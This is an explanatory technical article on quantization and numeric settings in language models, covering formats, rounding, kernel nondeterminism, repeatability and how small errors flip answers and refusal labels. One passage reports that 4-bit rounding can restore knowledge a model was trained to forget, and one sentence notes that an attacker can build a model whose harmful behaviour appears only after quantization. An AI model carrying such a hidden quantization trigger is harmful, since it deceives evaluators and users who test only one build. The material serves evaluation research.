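# Are behaviour changes caused by quantization properties of a language model or of its numeric setting?

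## Weights, number formats and inference software

Quantization means rounding each of a language model's numbers to one of a small set of values, so that the numbers can be stored or computed with in fewer bits. People quantize models mainly to save memory. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, has about eight billion numbers. The manual page *quantize*, which documents the quantizing tool in the popular open-source program llama.cpp, lists the model's file size as 14.96 GiB at 16 bits per number and 4.58 GiB in a common 4-bit format. The 4-bit version also generated text about two and a half times as fast.

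The rounded model differs slightly from the one its developer trained, and it answers some questions differently. This difference is harder to measure because a different graphics processor (GPU) or a busier server can also change answers, even without quantization.

### From text to scores and back

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. Its weights are the numbers set during training. Given the tokens so far, the model performs multiplications and additions in many layers to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

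*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the last step with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, which gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

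Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, in this case "all". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about one time in three. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before it applies softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding. With either method, the software appends the new token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one, so a single different token changes the input to every later step.

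Evaluators can also test a model without having it generate text. To classify a film review, for example, they may compare the probabilities the model assigns to "positive" and "negative" as the next token and record the more probable word.

Jurafsky and Martin say that greedy decoding is deterministic when the context and the probabilities are the same. Keeping the probabilities the same is difficult because they come from a very long calculation in rounded numbers. A small disturbance in that calculation can reverse the order of two tokens with close scores.

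### Number formats

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its magnitude, and a mantissa that holds its significant digits. Adding exponent bits increases the format's range, while adding mantissa bits increases its precision. FP32, with 32 bits, is the traditional standard. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between exponent and mantissa.

| Format | Sign, exponent, mantissa bits | Next value above 1 | Largest value |
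|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 1.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 1.00098 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 1.0078 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 1.125 | 448 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 1.25 | 57,344 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 6 |

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate the loss of precision with the number 1.00012. FP32 stores it as 1.00012004, while FP16 and BF16 both round it to 1. NVIDIA, Intel and Arm proposed the two 8-bit layouts, E4M3 and E5M2, in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022). According to ONNX's *Float stored in 8 bits*, E4M3 is mostly for weights and E5M2 for gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights.

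INT8 has 256 evenly spaced integer values, from −128 to 127, and INT4 has 16, from −8 to 7. Most weights are small fractions, so the software multiplies each integer by a number called the scale to recover approximately the original weight. A group of neighbouring weights shares one scale, because storing a scale for every weight would cancel the memory savings.

NVFP4, a format for NVIDIA's recent GPUs, stores weights as 4-bit floating-point numbers with shared scales. Each weight is stored as 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. Every 16 values share an FP8 scale, and one FP32 scale covers the whole tensor, the array that holds the weights (NVIDIA, *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference*). The FP8 scale adds half a bit per value, for a total of 4.5 bits.

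GGUF is llama.cpp's file format and has its own number formats. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes the main ones. Q8_0 stores weights as 8-bit integers in blocks of 32, with one scale per block. If the scale takes 16 bits, this comes to 8.5 bits per weight. Q4_K stores 4-bit weights in super-blocks of 256, each divided into eight groups of 32. In the layout given in Modular's *block_Q4_K*, each group has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, and two 16-bit numbers per super-block rescale the scales and minimums. The total is (256 × 4 + 8 × 12 + 32) / 256 = 4.5 bits per weight.

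Q4_K_M, the name a user sees on a file, is a mixture of two formats. According to a model page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, it uses the 6-bit format Q6_K for half of the tensors of two types and Q4_K for the others. Kurt puts Q4_K_M at about 4.5 bits per weight, which matches the Q4_K blocks alone. The llama.cpp manual lists 4.89 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Some models are originally released in a format other than 16-bit. The developer of DeepSeek-R1-0528 released it in FP8, and Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* includes a file whose maker built it to match an official INT4 release. For such models, "unquantized" has no obvious meaning. "Build" is a safer term. It means one concrete file or configuration of a model in one number format, made by one quantizer with given options.

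### Rounding a group of weights

*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for rounding weights to N bits with a shared scale. The step Δ is the largest absolute weight divided by 2^(N−1), and each weight *w* becomes Δ × round(*w*/Δ). For the six weights 0.31, −0.80, 0.04, 0.17, −0.26 and 0.52 at 4 bits, Δ = 0.80 / 8 = 0.10.

| Weight | Weight ÷ 0.10 | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error | Error with an offset |
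|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.01 | +0.034 |
| −0.80 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 | +0.040 |
| 0.17 | 1.7 | 2 | 0.20 | +0.03 | −0.002 |
| −0.26 | −2.6 | −3 | −0.30 | −0.04 | −0.012 |
| 0.52 | 5.2 | 5 | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0 |

No error exceeds half a step, 0.05. If the largest weight had been +0.80, its integer would have been 8, but four signed bits can hold at most 7, so the software would have had to reduce it to 7. Kurt uses the standard approximation that errors are spread evenly over one step, with variance Δ²/12. This predicts a typical error of 0.029 for this group, and the root mean square of the six errors is 0.028. Adding one bit roughly halves the step, which cuts the variance to about a quarter.

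The last column uses a variant from Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025), *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?*, that stores an offset as well as a scale. The lowest weight maps to 0, the highest to 15, and the step is (0.52 + 0.80) / 15 = 0.088. This is also 4-bit rounding to the nearest value, but it produces different errors. If the model multiplies each of the six weights by an input of 1 and adds the results, the exact answer is −0.02. The first recipe gives −0.10 and the variant gives +0.04, so two builds at the same bit width give answers with opposite signs.

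A weight's rounding error also depends on the other weights in its group. If the −0.80 were −1.60, the step would double for the entire group, and the error on 0.31 would grow from 0.01 to 0.09. In a format with small blocks, a large weight affects only a few others in this way. Whatever the method, the quantizer rounds the weights once and writes the result to the file, so every later run starts from the same errors.

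Three quantizers come up often. Round-to-nearest rounds the weights as shown in the table and uses only the weights. GPTQ runs sample text, called calibration data, through the model and adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to offset the errors from earlier rounding. AWQ uses calibration data to find the weights that multiply large inputs, then scales those weights up before rounding and scales the inputs down to match. This reduces the relative error where it would do the most harm.

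The choice of quantization method can matter more than the stated bit width. Lin and colleagues rounded OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, to 3 bits in groups of 128 and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity was 10.86 at 16 bits, 23.54 after round-to-nearest and 11.39 after AWQ. At 4 bits the ranking of methods is less settled. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Kurtić and colleagues found GPTQ and AWQ almost level on academic benchmarks (49.8 and 50.1), but on open-ended chat and coding tasks GPTQ averaged 52.3 and AWQ 49.4, against 53.7 for the 16-bit model. Earlier comparisons had favoured AWQ or found a tie. Kurtić and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their broader benchmarks and partly to GPTQ's settings for clipping extreme weights and its calibration text. The quantizing tool of llama.cpp also has an optional setting, an "importance matrix" file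 that guides the rounding, so two files with Q4_K_M in their names may contain different numbers.

### Weights, activations and the KV cache

A model's weights are the same for every prompt. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from a particular prompt, so software can round them only while the model runs. Activations are harder to round well because some are up to 100 times larger than the average, as Kurtić and colleagues note. When a group of numbers shares one scale, one such outlier makes the rounding coarser for the whole group. In the usual shorthand, W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for each.

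The KV cache stores intermediate results (called keys and values) for the tokens the model has already processed, so that it need not recompute them for every new token. The cache takes up a lot of memory on long texts, and users can often choose to store it at lower precision too. They set this in the inference software, and it does not change the model file.

The distinction between quantizing weights and changing the arithmetic is not always clear. According to Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide, llama.cpp's formats quantize only the weights, and the program converts them back to higher precision for computation. But Kurt points out that some of its routines temporarily round activations to Q8_0 within a single operation. The same file may therefore be run with different arithmetic on different hardware.

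### Order of addition, kernels, batches and engines

Unlike in ordinary arithmetic, the order of a floating-point sum can change the result, because the computer rounds after every step. Yuan and colleagues give an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, where the next value above 1 is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1.0 gives 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives a result that rounds back to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds back to 1.0. In FP32 both orders give the same answer.

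A model constantly computes sums like this, each with thousands of terms. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on the hardware. To save time, a kernel may split a long sum among a GPU's cores and then combine the partial results. Where it splits the sum determines the order of addition.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a GPU repeated the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times and produced identical bits every time. The paper uses this result to argue against the idea that outputs vary because the GPU's cores finish in a random order. The answers for a single row of numbers did change when the row was multiplied together with 2,047 others instead of alone.

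Such a set of inputs processed together is a batch. Servers batch requests from many users for efficiency, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. A user who sends the same prompt twice at temperature 0 may therefore get two different answers, for reasons that have to do with other people's traffic. (Batch-invariant kernels remove this dependence.)

The engine is the software that loads the weights, selects the kernels, forms the batches and manages the cache. vLLM and SGLang are built mainly for servers, while llama.cpp began on personal computers. Even a single request involves more than one kind of arithmetic. *Llamas on the Web* (Levine, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prefill from decode. In prefill, the engine processes the whole prompt at once by multiplying matrices with matrices. In decode, it produces one token at a time and often multiplies a matrix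 with a single vector.

The numeric setting consists of the number format, quantizer, kernels, hardware, batching and cache precision. It can have a large effect even when the weights stay the same. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes out long chains of reasoning, on the AIME 2024 competition problems with greedy decoding in BF16. They tested twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and changed nothing else. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve, but did not vary when they used FP32. An evaluator who compared a 4-bit build on one of these machines with the BF16 model on another could easily have mistaken a gap of that size for an effect of quantization. When two runs of "the same model" differ, it is therefore unclear whether the evaluator has measured the trained model, one build of it,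 or one way of running it.

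## What it takes to call a behaviour a property of the model

Suppose an evaluator downloads a 4-bit file of an open model, sends it 500 harmful requests and finds that it refuses 60% of them. "This build refuses 60% of these requests" is a claim about that one file. "The model refuses 60% of these requests" is a claim about the released model, so it also covers other people's copies, in other formats and on other machines, as long as they run the model in some reasonable way. If the evaluator had sent the requests to a company's online service instead, the result would describe a served system, meaning a build together with the engine, hardware, traffic, hidden instructions and filters in use that week.

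*Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of computation that models carry out without writing it down, reports experiments on public 4-bit files of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The available GPU memory could not hold anything larger. The paper lists both files with their quantizers' options. Both models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel sub-networks (experts) and use only a few of them for each token. Although both files are labelled "4-bit", they differ in which parts are quantized. The DeepSeek file has AWQ weights, with one attention component left at 16 bits. In the Kimi file, only the routed experts (those selected separately for each token) are at 4 bits, and all the attention projections are at 16.

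Claims about served systems often appear in the same table as claims about models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, compares the company's V4 models with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on very long texts. Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of those two models, so DeepSeek could only measure them as services.

### Single items and rates

A claim can also concern one item ("the model refuses this request") or a rate ("the model refuses 60% of these requests"). A flip is an item whose answer or label differs between two runs or two builds, and the flip rate is the share of such items. A shift is the net change in a rate. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, a build gets 40 wrong that its original got right and 38 right that its original got wrong. The flip rate is 7.8%, but the shift in accuracy is only 0.2 points. The shift cannot exceed the flip rate,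 but it can be zero even when the flip rate is large. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) reports a 4-bit build with a net loss of six correct answers in 31,275, although 436 of its answers had got worse.

The same happens with labels such as "refused" and "complied". Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 8-bit versions on harmful requests, after supplying the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. The label changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the prompts, but the rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points, and every interval for that change included zero. Kaya attributes this to many of the replies being close to the boundary between complying and refusing, where a tiny disturbance can change the label in either direction.

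A rate can therefore be stable even when the answers to many individual items are not. A screenshot of one bad answer is good evidence about the run that produced it, but much weaker evidence about the model unless someone has checked that the answer persists under small disturbances.

### Two tests

Measurement science has long dealt with similar problems. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a dictionary of measurement terms from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines the measurand as the quantity that someone intends to measure. One example in its entry *2.3 measurand* is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C. The rod's length is different at 23 °C, so anyone who measures it at that temperature has to correct the result.

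The vocabulary also separates two kinds of repetition. Under a repeatability condition, according to JCGM's *2.20 repeatability condition of measurement*, the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location all stay the same, and the measurements follow one another within a short time. Under a reproducibility condition, as JCGM defines it, the locations, operators and measuring systems differ. (These definitions are from the third edition. A draft of the next one went to ballot in April 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DGuide 99*.)

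Two tests apply to results from a language model. A result is repeatable if rerunning the same build in the same setting produces it again. It is invariant if it stays the same, within a stated tolerance, when the numeric setting, engine or decoding changes within a stated range.

In its note on repeatability, the committee says that a condition counts as a repeatability condition only with respect to a specified set of conditions. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that one running vLLM server reproduced its own results bit for bit, while a fresh server with identical options differed by up to 0.94 in a logit. That build was repeatable if "the same setting" meant the same server process, but not if it meant the same command. In its note on reproducibility, the committee asks for a statement of which conditions changed and which did not. A report that a result held up in other engines is therefore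 incomplete until the evaluator lists the engines and says what stayed fixed.

If a claim is about the released model, the build is part of the measuring system, and switching builds tests whether the behaviour stays the same. Switching builds can't test a claim about one particular build in this way, because it replaces the thing being measured.

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, tested whether models' benchmark scores stay the same across inference software. They ran three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on six benchmarks in five software backends, always at 16 bits on one GPU with greedy decoding. On a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over 14 metrics, Gemma-3-1B's scores never differed from the baseline by more than 0.010, but Llama-3.2-1B's differed by 0.055 in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp.

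| Repeatable? | Invariant? | Example | Claim it licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Gemma-3-1B's average scores in the five backends that Masoudian and colleagues tested | "The model scores this much, to within about 0.01, at 16 bits in these backends" |
| Yes | No | A 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B in which Kaya measured a refusal shift that is absent from the Q4_K_M build | "This build refuses more often than its original" |
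| Not item by item | Yes, as a rate | The word "the", sampled with a probability of 0.33: no single draw is predictable, but any engine that computes the same probabilities produces it about a third of the time | "The model continues with 'the' about a third of the time", and nothing about the next draw |
| No | No | A BF16 score on the AIME problems from a busy shared server, given the 9-point spread that Yuan and colleagues found across GPUs and batch sizes | A range of scores for one served system on stated dates |

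The third row is possible only because the two tests apply to different quantities. A quantity that varies between identical runs cannot stay fixed when the conditions change. Even when single answers fail to repeat, an evaluator can still establish a rate by running each item several times or using enough items.

### Why repeating a result is not enough

A build's rounding errors are fixed, so greedy decoding with fixed kernels gives the same text on the hundredth run as on the first, and the repeats add no evidence. The two 4-bit recipes in the six-weight example gave answers with opposite signs, and each would give its own answer every time. Repetition can reveal random error, but not an error that is identical in every run, because a repeatability condition holds its possible causes fixed.

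Output can be exactly repeatable and still depend on the arithmetic used to compute it. Blagojevich and Sunderland describe an experiment by Chen (2026), who changed only the kernel for 8-bit matrix multiplication inside vLLM. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, each kernel reproduced its own output bit for bit, even after a restart, but no generated sequence was the same under both kernels. An evaluator with access to only one kernel would have seen the same output every time and might have concluded that the texts were characteristic of the model.

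Batch-invariant kernels do not settle the matter either, because they fix one order of addition among many possible ones.

A repeatable result is real even if it isn't invariant, because everyone who runs the same file in the same way will get it. Blagojevich and Sunderland therefore distinguish between two kinds of disagreement. They treat a quantized build's departure from its original as part of the tradeoff for saving memory, since somebody changed the build on purpose. But they call disagreement between two identically configured servers a defect to fix, because nobody changed anything.

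### Whose property is a score?

Masoudian and colleagues treat a score as a joint property of a model, a prompt, an evaluation harness (the software that runs the test) and possibly the computing environment. Their data strongly support this view, since the score of Llama-3.2-1B can move by five points depending on the other factors. But if a score is strictly a joint property, it can't be used to predict behaviour in untested settings, which is the purpose of most evaluations. A developer who tests a model before release, for example, wants to know how users' copies will behave. The view also obscures a difference between models that the study found. Moving from the baseline to vLLM changed the average scores of Llama and Gemma by at most 0.001 and those of Qwen2.5-1.5B by 0.025. Dependence on the setting therefore varies from model to model, and an evaluator can measure it.

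Evaluators always generalise from what they measured to something they did not, so the useful question is how much evidence they have for doing so. Another view is that they only ever measure the build, since every score comes from some file. For a company that ships one file inside a phone app, that file's behaviour is what matters. Kaya's advice to compare each build with its original gives this view some support, because neither bits per weight nor the loss in predicting text showed which builds would shift. But Chen's two kernels ran the same weights and produced different text, so by the same reasoning the build is also an abstraction and evaluators only ever measure single runs.

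The third view is that a score belongs to the model if it is invariant over a stated range of settings, for example "accuracy stays within two points across BF16, FP8 and Q8_0, in vLLM and llama.cpp, with greedy decoding". Anyone can test such a claim, and a single build within the range whose accuracy differs by six points refutes it. This view is the most useful of the three for claims about models, but it also takes the most work, because it requires several builds and engines while the others require one.

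Whether a behaviour counts as a property of the model also depends on choosing a sensible range of ways to run the model. If the range is too narrow, the claim is trivial. For example, one of Masoudian and colleagues' five backends is a thin wrapper around the same model object as the baseline, and all three models scored identically in both. If the range is too wide, no behaviour qualifies. Kaya excluded a broken GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B from the analysis because its loss on reference text rose by 9.3 nats per token, compared with 0.14 for the default 4-bit build. Few people would consider that build a reasonable way to run the model, but an evaluator needs a rule for excluding such builds before looking at the behaviour in question. Otherwise, the evaluator will end up judging builds reasonable because they agree with the result.

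The tolerance needs the same care, because a test can find no significant difference even when there is one. Kaya counted a build as equivalent to its original only if the 90% interval for the shift lay within 5 points of zero. For two of the three models, the human-labelled samples showed no significant shift, but the intervals were too wide to establish equivalence.

The steel rod is an imperfect analogy. Engineers know how much steel expands per degree, so they can measure the rod at 23 °C and calculate its length at 20 °C. Nobody has a comparably dependable formula for calculating a model's refusal rate at 16 bits from its rate at 4 bits, so evaluators have to test the model across the range of precisions.

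### Models released in low precision

The 16-bit file is an obvious reference for Llama-3.1-8B because Meta released the model in that form. Several recent models have no such file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two mixture-of-experts models whose expert weights make up more than 90% of the total. These weights were in a format called MXFP4 during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. MXFP4 uses the same 4-bit floating-point values as NVFP4 but stores one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, so each weight takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits. This lets the larger model fit on a single 80 GB GPU.

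DeepSeek released R1-0528 in FP8 and used lower precision for part of V4 in 2026. NVIDIA lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro as using FP4 for the experts and FP8 for the other parameters. DeepSeek used quantization-aware training, in which the model adapts to rounding during training. The training software keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights. At each step it rounds the experts' weights to FP4, expands them to FP8 for the computation, and applies the resulting updates to the master copy. To generate answers for reinforcement learning, DeepSeek ran the model on actual FP4 weights so that its behaviour would match the deployed version. A 32-bit copy therefore exists, but post-training shaped the behaviour of the rounded weights, and the unrounded ones might behave differently.

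Moonshot AI has taken a similar course with its Kimi models, releasing Kimi K2.6 in INT4. NVIDIA's page for the successor, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), says that Moonshot used MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations from supervised fine-tuning onward. A Hugging Face user asked when a BF16 version would appear, and others quoted Moonshot's technical report, which says that the experts are in MXFP4 throughout post-training while attention and several other parts stay at higher precision.

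For these models, the format is part of what the developer released. Software can convert an MXFP4 file to BF16, but this only stores the same coarse values in a wider format. BF16 can hold them exactly because the scales are powers of two. The larger file is therefore no closer to an original, and running it may change the arithmetic if the activations go from 8 bits to 16. "The effect of quantization" has to mean the difference between the released file and some other build, even when both have 4-bit weights.

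Hardware companies already publish such builds. NVIDIA (2026) converted Kimi K3 to NVFP4 in August. The chip maker AMD made its own version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and compared it with DeepSeek's file on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. AMD's *DeepSeek V4 Pro MXFP4* reports 93.6% for the new build and 94.9% for DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's file is the right baseline, but the two totals cannot show whether the gap, about 17 of the benchmark's 1,319 problems, is more than chance. Testing that would require both builds' answers to each problem.

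### When 4-bit rounding undid unlearning

A claim about a model can be badly wrong if it rests on tests in only one numeric format, as a study of unlearning showed. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular material, such as copyrighted books, without retraining the model from scratch. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied six unlearning methods to models that had learned the Harry Potter novels or a set of BBC news articles, then rounded the models' weights to 4 bits. With the methods that were also designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models kept on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding.

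One of these unlearning methods cut the model's score for reciting the novels word for word from 99.8 to 13.0. After 4-bit rounding, the score rose to 75.6, compared with 85.3 for a model that had never unlearned anything and was rounded the same way. Using GPTQ or AWQ instead of plain rounding made little difference in the tests on news articles. At 8 bits, the unlearning mostly held.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by the size of the changes. Unlearning methods adjust the weights only slightly, to protect the model's other abilities. In the six-weight example, the 4-bit step was 0.10. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, both values round to 0.30, and the change disappears. At 8 bits the step is 0.00625, and the two values round to different numbers. Some changes survive at 4 bits; for example, a weight that moves from 0.34 to 0.36 crosses a rounding boundary, so its rounded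 value goes from 0.30 to 0.40. But a change of 0.02 crosses a boundary only about one time in five.

The claim that the model had forgotten the novels thus applied only to the 16-bit and 8-bit builds. Later work confirmed the effect and found that it depends heavily on how the unlearning is done. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that retained knowledge of the news articles rises from about 13% to 54% on average after 4-bit rounding. They trace the problem to training that settles in a narrow valley of the loss landscape, where even a small change in the weights brings the knowledge back. Their remedy is to simulate rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning and to update only some layers. With one standard method, this lowered the 4-bit score for knowledge the model was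 supposed to forget from 50.1 to 28.3, about the same as at full precision (28.9), but the score for knowledge it was supposed to keep also fell, from 47.7 to 32.8.

Other methods withstand rounding to different degrees. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised one of the four forgetting scores by 71 points for SimNPO, but lowered all four for RMU. For the paper's own method, the scores rose by 9.4 points at worst. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concentrates the changes in small added matrices so that the changes are large enough to survive rounding. *KUDA* (2026), which alters the model's internal representations, found no consistent recovery of forgotten knowledge at 8 or 4 bits. Forgetting can therefore be invariant across these formats, but a test at 16 bits alone cannot show that it is.

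Nobody intended the recovery in these experiments, but Kaya notes from earlier research that an attacker can deliberately build a model whose harmful behaviour appears only after quantization.

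## How a small numerical change flips an answer

Whether a small change in the logits alters a greedy choice depends on the margin, which is the gap between the two highest logits. In the four-word example, "all" had a logit of 1.2 and "the" had 0.9, so the margin was 0.3.

Rounding can flip the answer only by changing the margin between the two logits. If it raises both logits by 0.2, the margin stays at 0.3 and the choice doesn't change. When a test has two fixed labels, such as "refuse" and "comply", it helps to give the margin a sign, for example positive when "refuse" has the higher logit, so that a change of sign means the answer has flipped.

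### The additive-noise model

Let *m* be the margin before the disturbance and *m* + ε the margin after it. In the simplest model, ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If *m* is positive, the answer flips when ε is below −*m*. Since ε/σ is a standard normal variable, the probability of a flip is Φ(−*m*/σ), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The distribution is symmetric, so a flip is equally likely for a negative margin of the same size, and the probability for either sign is Φ(−|*m*|/σ).

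| Margin | Flip probability, σ = 0.25 | Flip probability, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 42% | 46% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 1 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

A near tie is almost a coin toss under either disturbance, while a margin of four σ is practically safe.

These probabilities describe groups of items, because any one item either always flips or never does when the rounding errors and kernels are fixed. At σ = 0.25, the model predicts that about 42 of every 100 items with a margin of 0.05 will flip. A second quantized build is not an independent draw, because texts that one method damages badly tend to be damaged by others too. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods and found that their errors on the same texts had an average correlation of 0.82.

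The flip rate for a whole test is the average of the formula over its items. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives a shortcut. Suppose margins close to zero are evenly spread, with a share ρ of items per unit of margin. Moving every margin 0.2 towards zero then flips the items with margins below 0.2, which are 0.2ρ of the total. Only half of all disturbances point towards zero, so the flip rate is about half of ρ times the average disturbance size. With σ = 0.25 the average size is 0.20, so if ρ is 0.1 the flip rate is 1%.

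Felicio checked this prediction on 19 language models compressed by methods including rounding weights, quantizing the cache, and removing weights or layers. Within each type of text, the typical flip rate was between 0.93 and 1.09 times the predicted rate.

The number of near ties depends on the test as well as the model. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, studied Laya, an encoder with 421 million parameters that reads a question with named options and returns a probability for each in a single pass. One 4-bit build changed 4.3% of Laya's decisions on questions like those in its training data, and 21.4% on 800 questions from public benchmarks. The rounding errors in the weights were the same both times, but only 4% of the familiar questions had a margin below 1, compared with 59% of the benchmark questions. The flip rate on an easy test is therefore a poor guide to the rate on a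 harder one.

The shortcut also helps interpret the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a figure that people who compress models often report. It measures how far the compressed model's probabilities are from the original's. For small disturbances, KL grows with the square of the disturbance, while flips grow in proportion to it. If one build has a quarter of another's KL on the same text, it should therefore have about half as many flips. Felicio found this pattern in Gemma-3 models that had gone through quantization-aware training. Their KL was 0.29 to 0.57 times that of ordinary quantized versions, and their flip rate was 0.55 to 0.77 times as high.

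### Testing the model on reward models

A reward model scores the quality of an answer to a prompt with a single number. Developers use these scores to train language models and to choose the best of several answers. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested the noise model on 30 combinations of a reward model and a 4-bit quantizer. Each item was a pair of answers, and the margin was the better answer's score minus the worse one's. They measured σ directly, as the standard deviation of the change in margin, rather than fitting it to the flips.

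In every combination, 88.9% to 100% of the flips occurred where the original margin was within two σ of zero. The formula gives about 98% if margins near zero are evenly spread. With the 4-bit format NF4, the two-σ band contained 24.9% of the comparisons for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 7.0% for an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. Larger models flipped less often mainly because fewer of their decisions were close relative to the noise.

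The formula was less accurate about the number of flips, predicting too many in all 30 combinations, typically by 20 to 45%. The gap could be wider on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 answer pairs. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in NF4, the formula predicted that 7.3% of held-out pairs would flip, but only 3.8% did. Shewale and colleagues do not explain the overprediction. Heavy tails may contribute, since a few very large errors raise σ without flipping many items. But they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, would produce only about 11% fewer flips among near ties at the same σ.

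The formula instead predicted too few flips in two of six settings with generative judges, which are ordinary language models asked whether answer A or answer B is better. Their margin is the gap between the logits for "A" and "B". The worst case was Qwen2.5-3B after plain 4-bit rounding, with a predicted flip rate of 23.6% and an observed rate of 37.6%. These judges sometimes flipped at margins of three to five σ, where almost no flips would occur under a Gaussian distribution. This matters for model evaluation because many multiple-choice tests also read answers from logits.

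The margin is therefore better at identifying fragile items than at predicting how many will flip. If one flipped and one unflipped RewardBench pair were picked at random, the flipped pair would have the smaller original margin about 93% of the time. Counting flips in a sample of 200 pairs predicted the flip rate in the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.99 points, compared with 2.35 for the noise model.

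### Flips without quantization

The same mechanism can flip answers when the weights do not change. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on fixed texts, first one at a time and then in batches of 32, and compared the top token at 32,640 steps. It changed at no steps in FP32, 45 in FP16 and 320 in BF16 (about 1%). Repeating the one-at-a-time run changed no top tokens in any format, so the flips came from batching.

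These counts are close to what the noise model predicts. Values in BF16 are eight times as far apart as in FP16. The standard deviation of the change in margin was also about eight times as large, 0.084 compared with 0.0105. The number of flips should rise by nearly the same factor, and it rose by a factor of 7.1.

In a separate FP16 run, all 62 flips occurred at the 4.3% of steps with a margin below 0.05. The largest disturbance in that run was 0.086, so steps with a wider margin could not flip, whereas Gaussian noise would leave some chance of a flip at any margin. The disturbances were also more regular than the word "noise" implies. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, which Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty take as a sign that the kernels were switching between a few fixed orders of addition.

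### Do margins shrink?

The noise model assumes that rounding has no preferred direction. Khan and Tiwari describe a rival account by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), who propose that quantization shrinks margins roughly linearly. In their formula, a margin *m* becomes *c* × *m* + *b*, with *c* usually below 1. Wu and colleagues report that this formula predicts flip rates for 16 language models.

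Shrinkage alone cannot flip an answer. If *c* is 0.8 and *b* is 0, a margin of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and a margin of −0.5 becomes −0.4, so both keep their signs. Flips require an offset *b* or remaining noise. The table shows the effect of each term when the remaining noise has σ = 0.25.

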